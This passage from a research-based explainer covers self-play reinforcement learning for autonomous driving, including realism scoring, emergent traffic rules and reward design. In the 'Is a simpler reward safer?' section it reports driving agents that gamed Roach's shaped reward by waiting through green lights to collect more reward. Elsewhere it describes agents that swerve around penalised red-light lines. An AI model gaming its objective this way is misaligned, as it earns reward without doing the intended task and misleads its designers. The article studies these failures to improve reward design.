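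Nearly a third of the participants mistook the human driver for a machine, so a model can pass as human with a score well below 100 percent. The study therefore compares each model's result with the human driver's. The rule-following model scored far below the human driver, and that gap is much wider than the gap in realism score between IDM and the learned drivers. Unlike most of the driving in a typical recording, however, cutting in involves negotiating with other drivers.

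*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether drivers can tell a language-model system from a person when they meet at a junction in two linked driving simulators. One person drives straight ahead, while either a second person or the system turns another car left across their path. The first driver then guesses who was in control and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The study reports that the system's driving came quite close to that of real drivers.

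An AI driver did worse on real roads. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), passengers rode in a highly automated car and said after each stretch of road whether they thought the driver was a human or an AI, or that they couldn't tell. The AI driver did not pass this test. Passengers feel corrections of the brakes and steering that people in other cars can hardly notice.

None of these drivers learned by self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues watched videos of their self-play policies and judged the one trained without human data less considerate than the one trained with it. They knew which policy they were watching, so their impression is weaker evidence than a blind test would be.

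### Why the most realistic driver wasn't the safest

SMART has the highest realism score in both 2026 studies. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, it caused a collision in 1.6 percent of scenes when it drove one car through recorded traffic, compared with 0.7 percent for self-play with 30 minutes of human data. When each policy drove all the cars, SMART's cars collided in 6.1 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent for the bare self-play policy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that SMART also left the road more often than the other drivers they tested.

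The way the score is calculated helps explain this. Collisions have a weight of 25 percent, so a car that crashes in all 32 futures loses about 0.25 points, as Cornelisse confirmed by adding artificial collisions to recorded drives. A car that crashes in only one of the 32 loses about 0.008. Cutting the share of drives that end in a crash from 2.1 to 0.7 percent would therefore raise the realism score by less than 0.004, even though it would prevent two thirds of crashes. A slightly more human distribution of speeds can easily raise the score by more than that.

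Waymo built the score for simulated traffic, where some bad driving is desirable. Montali and colleagues note that some drivers are distracted, and that a simulator with no collisions leaves out part of real traffic. There is no reason to make a self-driving car reproduce that part.

But a policy can become more realistic and safer at the same time. Of the three policies that Cornelisse and colleagues compared, the one trained by self-play alone was the least realistic. It also caused the most collisions in recorded traffic, in 2.1 percent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving made it more realistic and reduced collisions. Cornelisse proposes measuring safety and realism separately, treating crashes and road departures as failures that a policy has to avoid and judging human-likeness by how it yields, negotiates and chooses gaps.

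## Which rules of the road appear by themselves, and why?

A realism score is weak evidence of whether a policy follows priority rules at junctions. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu, who had set out to rebuild Gigaflow on the map of their own city, tested traffic rules one at a time. In August 2026 they reported that their policy follows some rules almost without fail and drives as if others did not exist.

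### Gigaflow's method on a real city map

Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a 200-by-200-metre area of Tartu. The simulator, PufferDrive, places 32 agents there, from bicycles to buses, and starts about a tenth of them as parked vehicles. It also adds as many as 48 stationary vehicles, as well as pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths and never react to traffic. Up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart, mark each agent's route.

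An agent earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, which it has to pass within 1 to 3 metres. If it hits another vehicle, it receives

$$R = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each agent. Alongside the red-light penalty and the small lane rewards, other terms penalise leaving the road and braking or turning harshly.

The reward has no term for giving way. Tartu's map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line, and the researchers treated every such line as a yield line because yield signs are far more common in the city. They didn't penalise crossing these lines because they wanted a car to stop there only if it had to let someone else pass.

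The team trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single graphics card. One, called Deep Sets, condenses information about its surroundings much as Gigaflow's network does, but also has a memory. The other is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it can compare every nearby object with every other. The Transformer runs more slowly, so it completed 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets and 9,500 for Gigaflow. Each network has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's.

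### Lanes, stop lines and crosswalks

The researchers ran their rule tests on the Tartu map and judged the Transformer's driving by eye. They set every reward weight to its maximum, so the policy drove in its most careful style.

In 128 scenes, a car had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane. It moved to the correct lane in 127 of them. Before right turns, it usually started changing lanes almost immediately and moved across gradually. Before left turns, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn, or 14 to 42 metres at 50 km/h.

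Another 63 scenes tested priority. In each, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another came from a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 37 scenes (59 percent) and the car from the side road in only 26 (41 percent). A split this uneven would often occur by chance.

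The researchers then reran the scenes with the stop lines hidden from the policy, and the same car gave way as before in 62 of the 63. In the remaining scene, the car on the side road gave way only when the line was hidden. Since the outcomes hardly changed, chance alone can't explain who yields. The policy may respond to small differences in distance, speed or road layout, but the researchers found no evidence in these tests that it uses the stop line.

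At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent of scenes, passed in front in 15 percent and passed behind in 71 percent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85 percent for crossing pedestrians. Passing behind someone who walks a fixed path avoids a collision with little delay. A real pedestrian might hesitate or step back as the car approaches, but none of the pedestrians the policy encountered did.

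### What went wrong in CARLA?

The team also tested both networks on the CARLA routes that Gigaflow had driven, and both got far lower driving scores.

| Routes | Transformer | Deep Sets | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test routes | 29 | 30 | 93 |
| LAV | 17 | 27 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 18 | 92 |

The Transformer completed between 67 and 84 percent of the distance on these routes but lost most of its points to traffic offences. To find out why, the researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent of them, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car needed to interact with. In 24 percent, the policy stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

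Many of these violations occur because the designers chose to treat stop signs as yield signs. CARLA penalises a car that slows down and then drives on through an empty junction, although the designers wanted it to do this. The 14 percent are failures whether the sign means stop or yield.

A mismatch between simulators also accounts for most of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. In about 84 percent, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator doesn't penalise that, but CARLA does if the car has not fully entered the junction. In the other 16 percent, the car drove around the red line through the oncoming lane.

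Some routes ended early. In 45 percent of scenarios, the policy went the wrong way at a junction and left its route, often because stopped vehicles blocked the path to the next waypoint. In 17 percent, it got stuck, either in a standoff with an oncoming car or halfway through a tight turn that it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unlike anything in training, which used only Tartu's roads.

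Collisions were rarer than you might expect from these scores. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow. Only two of the 15 happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. A policy can therefore ignore stop signs and still avoid most crashes. But in Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.2 percent of scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow.

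### Who crashes with whom?

The random weights in the Tartu reward allow a closer look at caution. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a collision costs 2 points for an agent with $C = 1$ and 0.1 points for one with $C = 0.05$. Suppose a car can reach its next waypoint only by pushing into a gap, and will crash with probability $p$ if it tries. Leaving aside all later rewards, the attempt pays if

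$$p \cdot C(1 + 0.1v) < (1 - p) \cdot 0.25$$

The first agent gains from trying only if the risk is below 11 percent. The second gains at any risk up to 71 percent.

Sisask and colleagues recorded the collisions in the last tenth of the Transformer's training. In 49 percent of them, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1. The weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 19 percent of vehicle pairs include such a vehicle. These pairs therefore collided about four times as often as the rest. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1 percent of pairs but 8 percent of collisions. The difference may be partly because a crash ends the drive only for vehicles with a weight of at least 0.5, so the more careless ones can crash again.

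When one driver put very little weight on avoiding crashes, the weight the other driver put on it made little difference. The researchers suggest that one driver has limited ability to prevent a collision unless the other also tries to avoid it.

### Road rules from noise and crowding

The Tartu tests show what one trained policy does, but they don't vary the training conditions to find out why. An earlier study, *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020), did vary them. It rewarded agents for reaching a destination quickly and penalised them for collisions and leaving the road. The reward also discouraged abrupt control but included nothing about lanes, traffic lights or priority.

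The agents sensed their surroundings through a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. The researchers made it unreliable by blanking out a random share of its beams at every step. They compared agents trained with different amounts of noise and different numbers of other cars.

In the traffic-light test, each car drove straight across a junction and controlled only its acceleration. It received the state of the light as a number (0, 0.5 or 1) with no assigned meaning. A car that trained alone had no reason to use the light. When more cars shared the junction, they began to use it to take turns, and did so more consistently as the noise increased. Each group could settle on any of the numbers as the signal to go, so the researchers worked out afterwards which number corresponded to red, yellow or green.

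Lanes developed in a similar way once the agents could choose their own paths. When there were only a few cars at a junction, they circled it as if it were a roundabout. With more cars, they kept to one side of the road, and groups of eight formed two lanes on the right. Blanking 25 or 50 percent of the beams made the lanes more consistent, but at 75 percent the agents no longer learned to drive well.

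Pal and colleagues also found several habits that people would recognise:

- **First come, first served:** at a junction copied from a real street, agents respected the priority of whoever arrived first about 85 percent of the time.
- **Safe gaps:** agents kept enough distance to slow to the speed of the car ahead in 98.45 percent of cases, compared with 99.56 percent for human drivers. They therefore broke this rule about 3.5 times as often as people.
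- **Fast lanes:** on a one-way highway, faster cars gathered on the right and slower ones on the left, the reverse of the usual arrangement in countries that drive on the right.

The researchers argue that an agent with full information can weave through traffic at speed, which they describe as aggressive and unlike human driving, while an agent that can't trust its sensors gains more from predictable traffic. The comparisons of noise and crowding support this explanation for lights and lanes. But the agents in the light test followed fixed paths, so they couldn't make a detour like the one through the oncoming lane in CARLA, and they looked more law-abiding than they might have with free steering.

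### Do the roads leave any choice?

There are several competing explanations for why driving learned without human examples resembles human driving. One, which Vinitsky gave Interconnects, is that roads, laws and norms leave drivers little freedom.

The lane test fits this explanation well. A car that turns left from the right-hand lane cuts across the path of any car going straight beside it, so the street layout makes the wrong lane risky. In training, the waypoints also lay along legal lanes, and an agent too far to one side would miss them.

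Speed is harder to explain this way, because the same street allows many speeds. In Waymax, the Tartu Transformer drove 20 percent farther than the recorded drivers, and Gigaflow drove 7 percent farther. The bare self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues also kept roughly to human routes but drove much too fast.

Traffic laws limit an agent's options only if the simulator enforces them. A kerb blocks a car, but nothing happens when a car crosses a painted line unless someone has written a penalty for it. Vinitsky acknowledges this for stop signs. His argument is therefore strongest for physics and street layout, and where it relies on law, it depends on what the designers put into the reward.

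### Does uncertainty make agents careful?

A second explanation starts with agents' uncertainty about each other. In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues hide each agent's destination and reward weights from the others. A car approaching a red light might stop, or it might run the light because its penalty for doing so is small. A few agents are willing to drive against traffic. Vinitsky told Interconnects that such drivers are useful in training because the others learn to be ready for them.

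An agent that can't predict what another will do benefits from leaving room and slowing down early, as people do near an erratic driver. The Tartu results also fit this, because the policy ran stop signs mostly when no other road user was affected and usually stopped when another vehicle was coming.

The strongest support comes from Pal and colleagues, because they changed the amount of uncertainty and saw the behaviour change with it. But they varied sensor noise, whereas Gigaflow's agents also face uncertainty about one another's intentions. Neither study trained agents with and without uncertainty about intentions while keeping everything else the same.

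If two cars meet at a junction and each is unsure what the other will do, caution can lead both to slow down and avoid a crash, but they still need some way to decide which goes first.

### Norms written into the reward

Designers can make that decision themselves. For example, the main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs. On the CARLA routes, Gigaflow's rate of stop-sign violations was 0.00 to 0.03, compared with 0.64 to 2.13 for the Tartu Transformer. This is weak evidence that the penalty works, because the two systems differ in many other ways, and Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements in the Gigaflow paper about how Gigaflow rewards behaviour at stop lines.

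Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in a smaller study, *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained cars together at three junctions without traffic lights. Each car had a stop sign, a yield sign or no sign, and if two cars had equal signs, the one coming from the right had priority.

Each agent saw a simple overhead picture in which cars with priority over it were black and cars that had to give way to it were white. An agent lost 1 point for crashing with a black car and 0.5 for crashing with a white one. It lost no points for going first out of turn as long as nobody crashed.

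To test whether the cars had learned the priority rule, Capasso and colleagues started them all at the same moment and speed, so that they reached the junction almost together. Every car respected priority in 98.5 percent of episodes at the easiest junction and 99.0 percent at the next. At the largest junction, where up to eight cars met, the figure fell to 86.3 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra space, which lets cars risk going first more often.

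Agents can therefore learn right of way by practising with copies of themselves if the designers give it a meaning. The designers did this in two ways, by marking cars black or white and by setting unequal penalties, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The colours alone might be enough, because both drivers can use them to reach the same decision about who should go first. Training with the same colours but equal penalties would test this.

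### Are people optimisers with limited eyesight?

The explanations so far are about the simulation, but the resemblance may also arise because people already behave much like reinforcement learners. According to the theory of *computational rationality*, people choose actions that are close to the best for their goals, given the limits of their senses, minds and bodies. Gustav Markkula, Jussi Jokinen, Antti Oulasvirta and their colleagues have used reinforcement learning to test this theory on pedestrians and drivers.

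For *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) used an experiment in which 20 people stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 25 or 50 km/h, and some braked to let them pass. Together with earlier research, the results point to four patterns:

- People cross more often when the car will take longer to arrive.
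- With the same time to arrival, they are more willing to cross in front of a faster car, which is farther away.
- When a car is braking for them and is already close, they cross sooner if it came more slowly.
- They also cross sooner if the car stops farther away.

The researchers trained an artificial pedestrian that earned 20 points for crossing safely, lost 20 if a car hit it, and lost a little for taking time. With perfect knowledge of the car's position and speed, it showed none of the four patterns and stepped out at once whenever it could cross safely.

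They then limited its eyesight. People can judge distance along a road from how far below the horizon an object appears, and a small error in that angle matters much more for distant objects. For a car at distance $d$ almost straight along the road, seen from eye height $h$, an angular error of $\sigma_v$ produces a distance error of about

$$\sigma_x = d\left(1 - \frac{h}{d\,\tan\!\left(\arctan\frac{h}{d} + \sigma_v\right)}\right)$$

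For eyes 1.6 metres above the ground, an angular error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) causes a distance error of 1.3 metres for a car 15 metres away and 16 metres for a car 60 metres away. The researchers also gave the pedestrian an aversion to *looming*, the rapid growth of an approaching object in the field of view.

With both changes, the model reproduced all four patterns. Its average crossing times were within 0.34 seconds of the human ones, compared with 2.90 seconds for the pedestrian with perfect sight. Judging by the model, the preference for crossing in front of faster cars, which earlier researchers had called a bias, may be a sensible response to poor information. The researchers behind the model say they can't fully explain why it helps.

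The researchers had little room to adjust the reward until it fitted the data, which matters because almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward. When they used just two fitted numbers for all 20 people, one for visual noise and one for looming, the average error rose only to 0.36 seconds. But the participants chose only when to press a button, so the test covers a small part of what people do in traffic.

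A later model includes the driver. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a pedestrian and a driver together and compared their behaviour with 34 real encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. The model limits both agents' sight, makes it tiring for the pedestrian to change speed, and delays the driver's control of the car.

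The full model's average displacement error was 2.87 metres, compared with 5.17 metres for agents without these limits. With no penalty for walking fast, the pedestrian rushed across first every time and the driver never yielded. The researchers fitted the limits to the same 34 encounters on which they tested the model, so its accuracy elsewhere is uncertain. Even the best version too often let the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real car had gone first.

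Similar models account for where drivers look. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (2020), Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta trained an agent to divide its attention between the road and a search task on a screen in the car. The agent's estimate of its position in the lane became less certain the longer it looked away, until looking back at the road was worth more than continuing the search. The model matched how people's glances and lane-keeping changed with speed and with the difficulty of the search.

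In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) present a newer version, which predicts that drivers look at the screen for longer on straight roads and when the car helps them stay in the lane. They stress that such behaviour is optimal only within the driver's limits and goals and isn't necessarily safe. A self-play agent that shared these limits could therefore also learn some of people's dangerous habits.

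These models make it plausible that optimisation can produce human-like timing and caution, provided the agent has human-like limits. The Tartu policy lacked one of these limits because it observed other road users perfectly, much like the artificial pedestrian that stepped out too readily. The models also do not explain how priority rules arise. In the Leeds study, the designers wrote in such a rule by deducting 30 points when the driver entered the crossing area without yielding to a nearby pedestrian.

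### Why lanes but not stop lines?

For each rule in the Tartu study, it helps to ask what an agent would lose by breaking it.

| Rule | What the Tartu policy did | What breaking the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Did so in 127 of 128 scenes | Risk of hitting a car alongside or missing a waypoint |
| Don't hit crossing traffic | No collisions in 63 scenes | Collision penalty |
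| Give way when coming from the side road | Did so in 41% of scenes | Nothing, if the other car brakes |
| Stop at a stop sign when nobody is near | Drove through | Nothing, and stopping takes time |
| Stop for a waiting pedestrian | Did so in 39% of scenes | Nothing, unless the pedestrian steps out |
| Don't run a red light | Sometimes drove around the line | Penalty, but only for crossing the line |

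The policy reliably follows the rules that protect it from a loss, mostly because of the street layout and the danger of collisions. The waypoints and lane rewards also help, but how much is unknown because Sisask and colleagues didn't repeat the lane test on a policy trained without them. Pal and colleagues found that lanes can form without any lane reward, but they didn't test whether cars choose the correct lane for a turn.

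Priority at a stop line is different because it is a *convention*, a shared habit that works only if others follow it too. Two cars meeting at the junction risk a collision if both go and waste time if both wait, but they do well if either one goes first. "The side road waits", "the main road waits" and "the closer car goes first" would all work. The Tartu reward is nearly the same under each of these rules, so it gives the agents little reason to prefer the one in the traffic code.

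The lights in Pal and colleagues' experiment also had no meaning at first, yet the agents learned to use them. The results may differ because Tartu's agents knew the exact position and speed of every nearby car, which was enough to settle who went first without looking at the line. Pal and colleagues found that agents relied on the lights least when their sensors worked well and there were few other cars. This explanation fits both studies, but nobody has tested it at stop lines.

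Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden vehicles and sensor errors to their simulator, mainly because a real car in Tartu will face both. The change would also test whether the agents start to use the stop line. If they did, they could still settle on the wrong meaning and let the car behind the line go first, because either meaning would work for agents that meet only copies of themselves. Something similar happened on the simulated highway, where the fast cars ended up on the right.

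## How does the reward make an agent patient, reckless or perverse?

The Tartu cars that swung around the red line did so because the reward penalized crossing it. An agent trained by self-play learns only from the map, the traffic it meets and penalties like this one, and small changes to the penalties can make a patient driver reckless.

### Gigaflow's nine terms

The reward in Gigaflow is the sum of nine terms. Before it sets off, each agent draws most of the weights at random from the ranges below. The last column is an informed guess at how cars would drive if the designers had left out only that term.

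| Term | Points | Driving without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination, where the car must slow to under 3 m/s | Cars cruise around with nowhere to go |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed | A crash costs only the rest of the trip |
| Off-road | −(0 to 3) | Cars cut corners across the pavement |
| Comfort | −(0 to 0.1) per step for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds | Late braking and sharp turns |
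| Lane | Small amounts for facing the right way and staying near the middle | Cars use whichever side of the road is clear |
| Velocity | +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s in the lane's direction | Slower learning and more gridlock |
| Reversing | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) per second | Cars back up to reach a goal behind them |
| Stop line | −(0 to 1) for crossing on red | A red light is only a hint that others may be crossing |
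| Time | −0.000025 per second, unless the car is stationary | Almost no change |

The entry for velocity comes from the designers' experience. Some of the others have indirect support, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed one weight at a time and watched how the trained policy drove. With a comfort weight near zero, it turned more aggressively. With a low weight on facing the right way, it made a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. With a low weight on red lights, it was more likely to run them.

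The paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix that defines the reward terms applies the stop-line penalty only to red lights. If the appendix is right, Gigaflow's low rate of stop-sign violations in CARLA needs another explanation.

None of the nine terms penalizes an agent for making someone else brake, swerve or wait. If one car cuts in and another has to brake hard, only the second car receives the comfort penalty.

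### How long will a car wait at a red light?

Discounting can make an agent impatient enough to run a red light. Take an invented example in which a car is waiting at a red light just before its destination. Arriving is worth 1 point, running the light costs $c = 0.5$, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99 per step of 0.3 seconds. Leaving aside the risk of a crash, waiting $n$ steps is the better choice if

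$$\gamma^n > 1 - c$$

A 10-second wait takes 33 steps and reduces the value of arriving to 0.72. The car loses 0.28 points by waiting and would lose 0.5 by running the light, so it waits. If the light stays red for 60 seconds, the car would lose 0.87 points by waiting, so it runs the light. It does this whenever the wait would be longer than about 21 seconds.

Gigaflow's real discount is ten times milder, at 0.999 per step.

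| Time at the light | Loss per point at 0.99 (invented example) | Loss per point at 0.999 (Gigaflow) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 30 seconds | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 60 seconds | 0.87 | 0.18 |

Even so, agents could gain by running a long red light. A Gigaflow trip has up to three waypoints and a destination, so an agent may have as many as 4 points left to earn beyond the light. It could then lose up to 0.73 points by waiting 60 seconds. Each agent's red-light penalty is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, so up to 73 percent of agents would gain by running the light. For a 10-second wait, the figure is at most 13 percent.

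The designers therefore capped red lights in training at 10 seconds. They write that agents with a substantial penalty for running red lights then never have a reason to run one. They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, which they say makes agents more willing to wait at lights and junctions. This second measure can't matter much at the published weight, because the time penalty would come to 0.00025 points over 10 seconds, while discounting reduces the value of a single arrival by about 130 times as much.

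Real red lights often last longer than 10 seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the agents wait at these too, and attribute this to the agents' "reactive nature". The policy has no memory, so it responds to the fiftieth second at a red light as it does to the fifth, and in training the best choice in that situation was always to stay put.

The test results fit this account. On the three sets of CARLA routes, Gigaflow's rate of red-light violations was between 0.00 and 0.04, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the best hand-written program, but these figures don't separate short red lights from long ones. The trick might fail for a policy with a memory, such as one of the two Tartu networks. It could learn that lights always change within 10 seconds, because it would never have seen a longer red light.

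### What should a rare crash cost?

Designers can't cap the time a car waits for a gap in traffic the way they can cap the length of a red light. At Gigaflow's most cautious setting, a car loses 4 points for a crash at 10 metres per second. Suppose a car that will earn 1 point at its destination can either push into a tight gap now or wait 30 seconds for a safe one. Waiting loses it 0.095 points. If a crash also ends the trip, pushing in has the higher expected reward whenever the risk of crashing is below 1.9 percent, though few people would accept a risk close to that to save half a minute.

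*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed why a much larger penalty, the obvious remedy, makes learning difficult. Its example is a car learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A crash earns $-r$ and happens with probability $p$, so crashes lower the average reward by $pr$.

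If one attempt in a million ends in a crash, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.001. A reckless style that completes 1 percent more of its overtakes would easily make up for that. For crashes to weigh as much as everything else, the penalty has to be at least about $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash, so about a million here. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it should be much larger than that.

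A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. Its variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $r$ at 10 million, the variance is 100 million and the standard deviation is 10,000, although nearly every attempt earns between −1 and 1. Measuring the average reward to within 0.1 would take about 10 billion attempts. Most batches of experience would contain no crash, which would make reckless driving look fine. When a crash did occur, it would outweigh everything else in its batch. A critic doesn't solve the problem, because it has to learn its estimates from the same noisy results. The three researchers were aiming for an even lower crash rate, one in a billion.

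They responded by taking safety out of the learned part. A trained policy chooses what they call *desires*: a target speed, a position across the road, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional planning program then looks for the path that best fits these desires, but rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another vehicle will be. The learned part can make the car timid or pushy, but it can't override these limits.

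The protection is only as good as the planner's predictions of where the other vehicles will be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the method to a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides. They used proprietary software and describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. Their reward included the comfort of people in the other vehicles, which Gigaflow's does not.

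### What crash rate would a reward accept?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for an entire drive.

The first comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. These rewards gave credit for progress along the way, and the crash penalty was too small to cancel that credit.

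The next test asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, the break-even point is the share of successful trips $p$ for which

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Knox and colleagues converted each result into kilometres per crash and compared it with estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Two caveats make little difference to a gap that large. The figure for the teenager is rough, because the researchers multiplied the age group's crash risk by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine papers was also about a racing game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

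Gigaflow's reward would also do badly on this test. On a trip without waypoints, arriving earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0, and a crash at 10 metres per second costs 4 points at the most cautious setting. Ignoring the small terms, driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in five ends in a crash. For a 2 km trip, that threshold is one crash every 9 km by the researchers' formula. Yet the policy drove 3 million km between incidents with the same weights.

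The test shows which driving earns more reward than not driving at all, but training pushes agents toward driving that earns more still. If a car can avoid a crash by braking a second earlier, it loses perhaps a few thousandths of a point, so a penalty of 4 is ample. Gigaflow's agents also made at least 800 million trips in training, enough to meet many events that happen once in a million trips. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely takes much longer, as it does for the car waiting for a gap. Such cases were probably rare in Gigaflow's long test, where the other cars were equally careful.

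Knox and colleagues discuss a practical reason for mild crash penalties. At the start of training an agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very high, it may learn never to move. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the driving improves.

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, in addition to the outcomes that matter. This practice, called *reward shaping*, speeds up learning but can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that explained their reward design said they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the driving looked right. This removes the faults designers notice, but the reward may still cause trouble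 in situations they never watched.

### Is a simpler reward safer?

*CaRL* shows that a heavily shaped reward can produce perverse driving. Jaeger and colleagues first trained agents with the reward from Roach, an earlier driver for CARLA. At every step, it rewards a car for having the speed, position and direction that hand-written rules prescribe. The prescribed speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car keeps collecting reward. Because CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, some agents learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more reward during the next red. Most eventually unlearned this, but the finished policies still slowed down when approaching a green light, apparently so that they would reach it on red.

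*CaRL* replaces all this with a reward for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 if the car obeys a minor rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that covered 0.2 percent of the route while speeding would earn 0.1 points. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and also subtracts $T = 1$ from the reward. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting.

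The simple reward needed larger batches of experience to work well. The table gives CARLA driving scores for agents trained with each reward, by the number of samples used in each network update.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batches, agents trained on Roach's reward got stuck barely driving, which still earned them points for position and direction. The simple reward also made longer training practical, because large batches let many computers collect experience at once. That is how the *CaRL* policy reached its score of 64. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, but it had trained on 30 times as much experience. A hand-written program scored higher, at 73, but it had inside information about the staged emergencies on the route.

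Ending the drive after a violation also discourages an impatient agent from running red lights, because it would lose all the value of the remaining route, whereas waiting loses only some of it. This deterrent weakens as the car nears the end of its route and has less left to lose. In nuPlan, the simulation continues after the car has finished its route, when the agent would otherwise have nothing to lose from a violation, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small reward for every further moment without one.

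*CaRL* would still fail the first test by Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the final penalty small so that beginners aren't punished for trying to drive. Knox and colleagues had also pointed out a flaw in rewarding progress itself. A taxi that always stops halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

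A simple reward is easier to check for loopholes, but it isn't necessarily safe. Cornelisse and colleagues used an even simpler reward than *CaRL*, and their agents drove much too fast. *CaRL*'s reward includes a factor for speeding, but its policy trained among the simulator's own traffic instead of copies of itself, so its results provide little evidence of how it would treat drivers who adapt to it.

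### Teaching a racing driver manners

Researchers had earlier used a racing game to test whether a reward can teach an agent to be considerate to people. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that a team led by Sony AI built to compete with the best human players of *Gran Turismo Sport*. When it drove alone, Sophy became faster than the best players with only a reward for progress along the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting walls and letting the tyres slip. A bonus for gaining ground on opponents taught it to overtake. It lost the same amount when an opponent gained on it, so it couldn't build up reward by passing the same car again and again.

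Racing etiquette was harder to put into numbers. Human stewards decide who deserves a penalty after a collision and take the circumstances into account, whereas the game only reports that two cars have touched. The team tried to work out who was to blame and to punish Sophy accordingly. Stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive, so the team switched to penalties that applied more broadly:

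- **Any collision:** a fixed penalty, no matter who caused it.
- **Hitting a car from behind:** a penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at twice the difference costs four times as much.
- **Unsporting collisions:** an extra penalty on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. It applied if Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend, unless an opponent had run into it from behind.

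The team added the third penalty because raising the first one made Sophy very timid at Sarthe. When they removed parts of the collision penalties in later experiments, Sophy became notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged it much too unsporting. Sophy also became too aggressive if it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and lost its competitive edge if it trained against an aggressive opponent.

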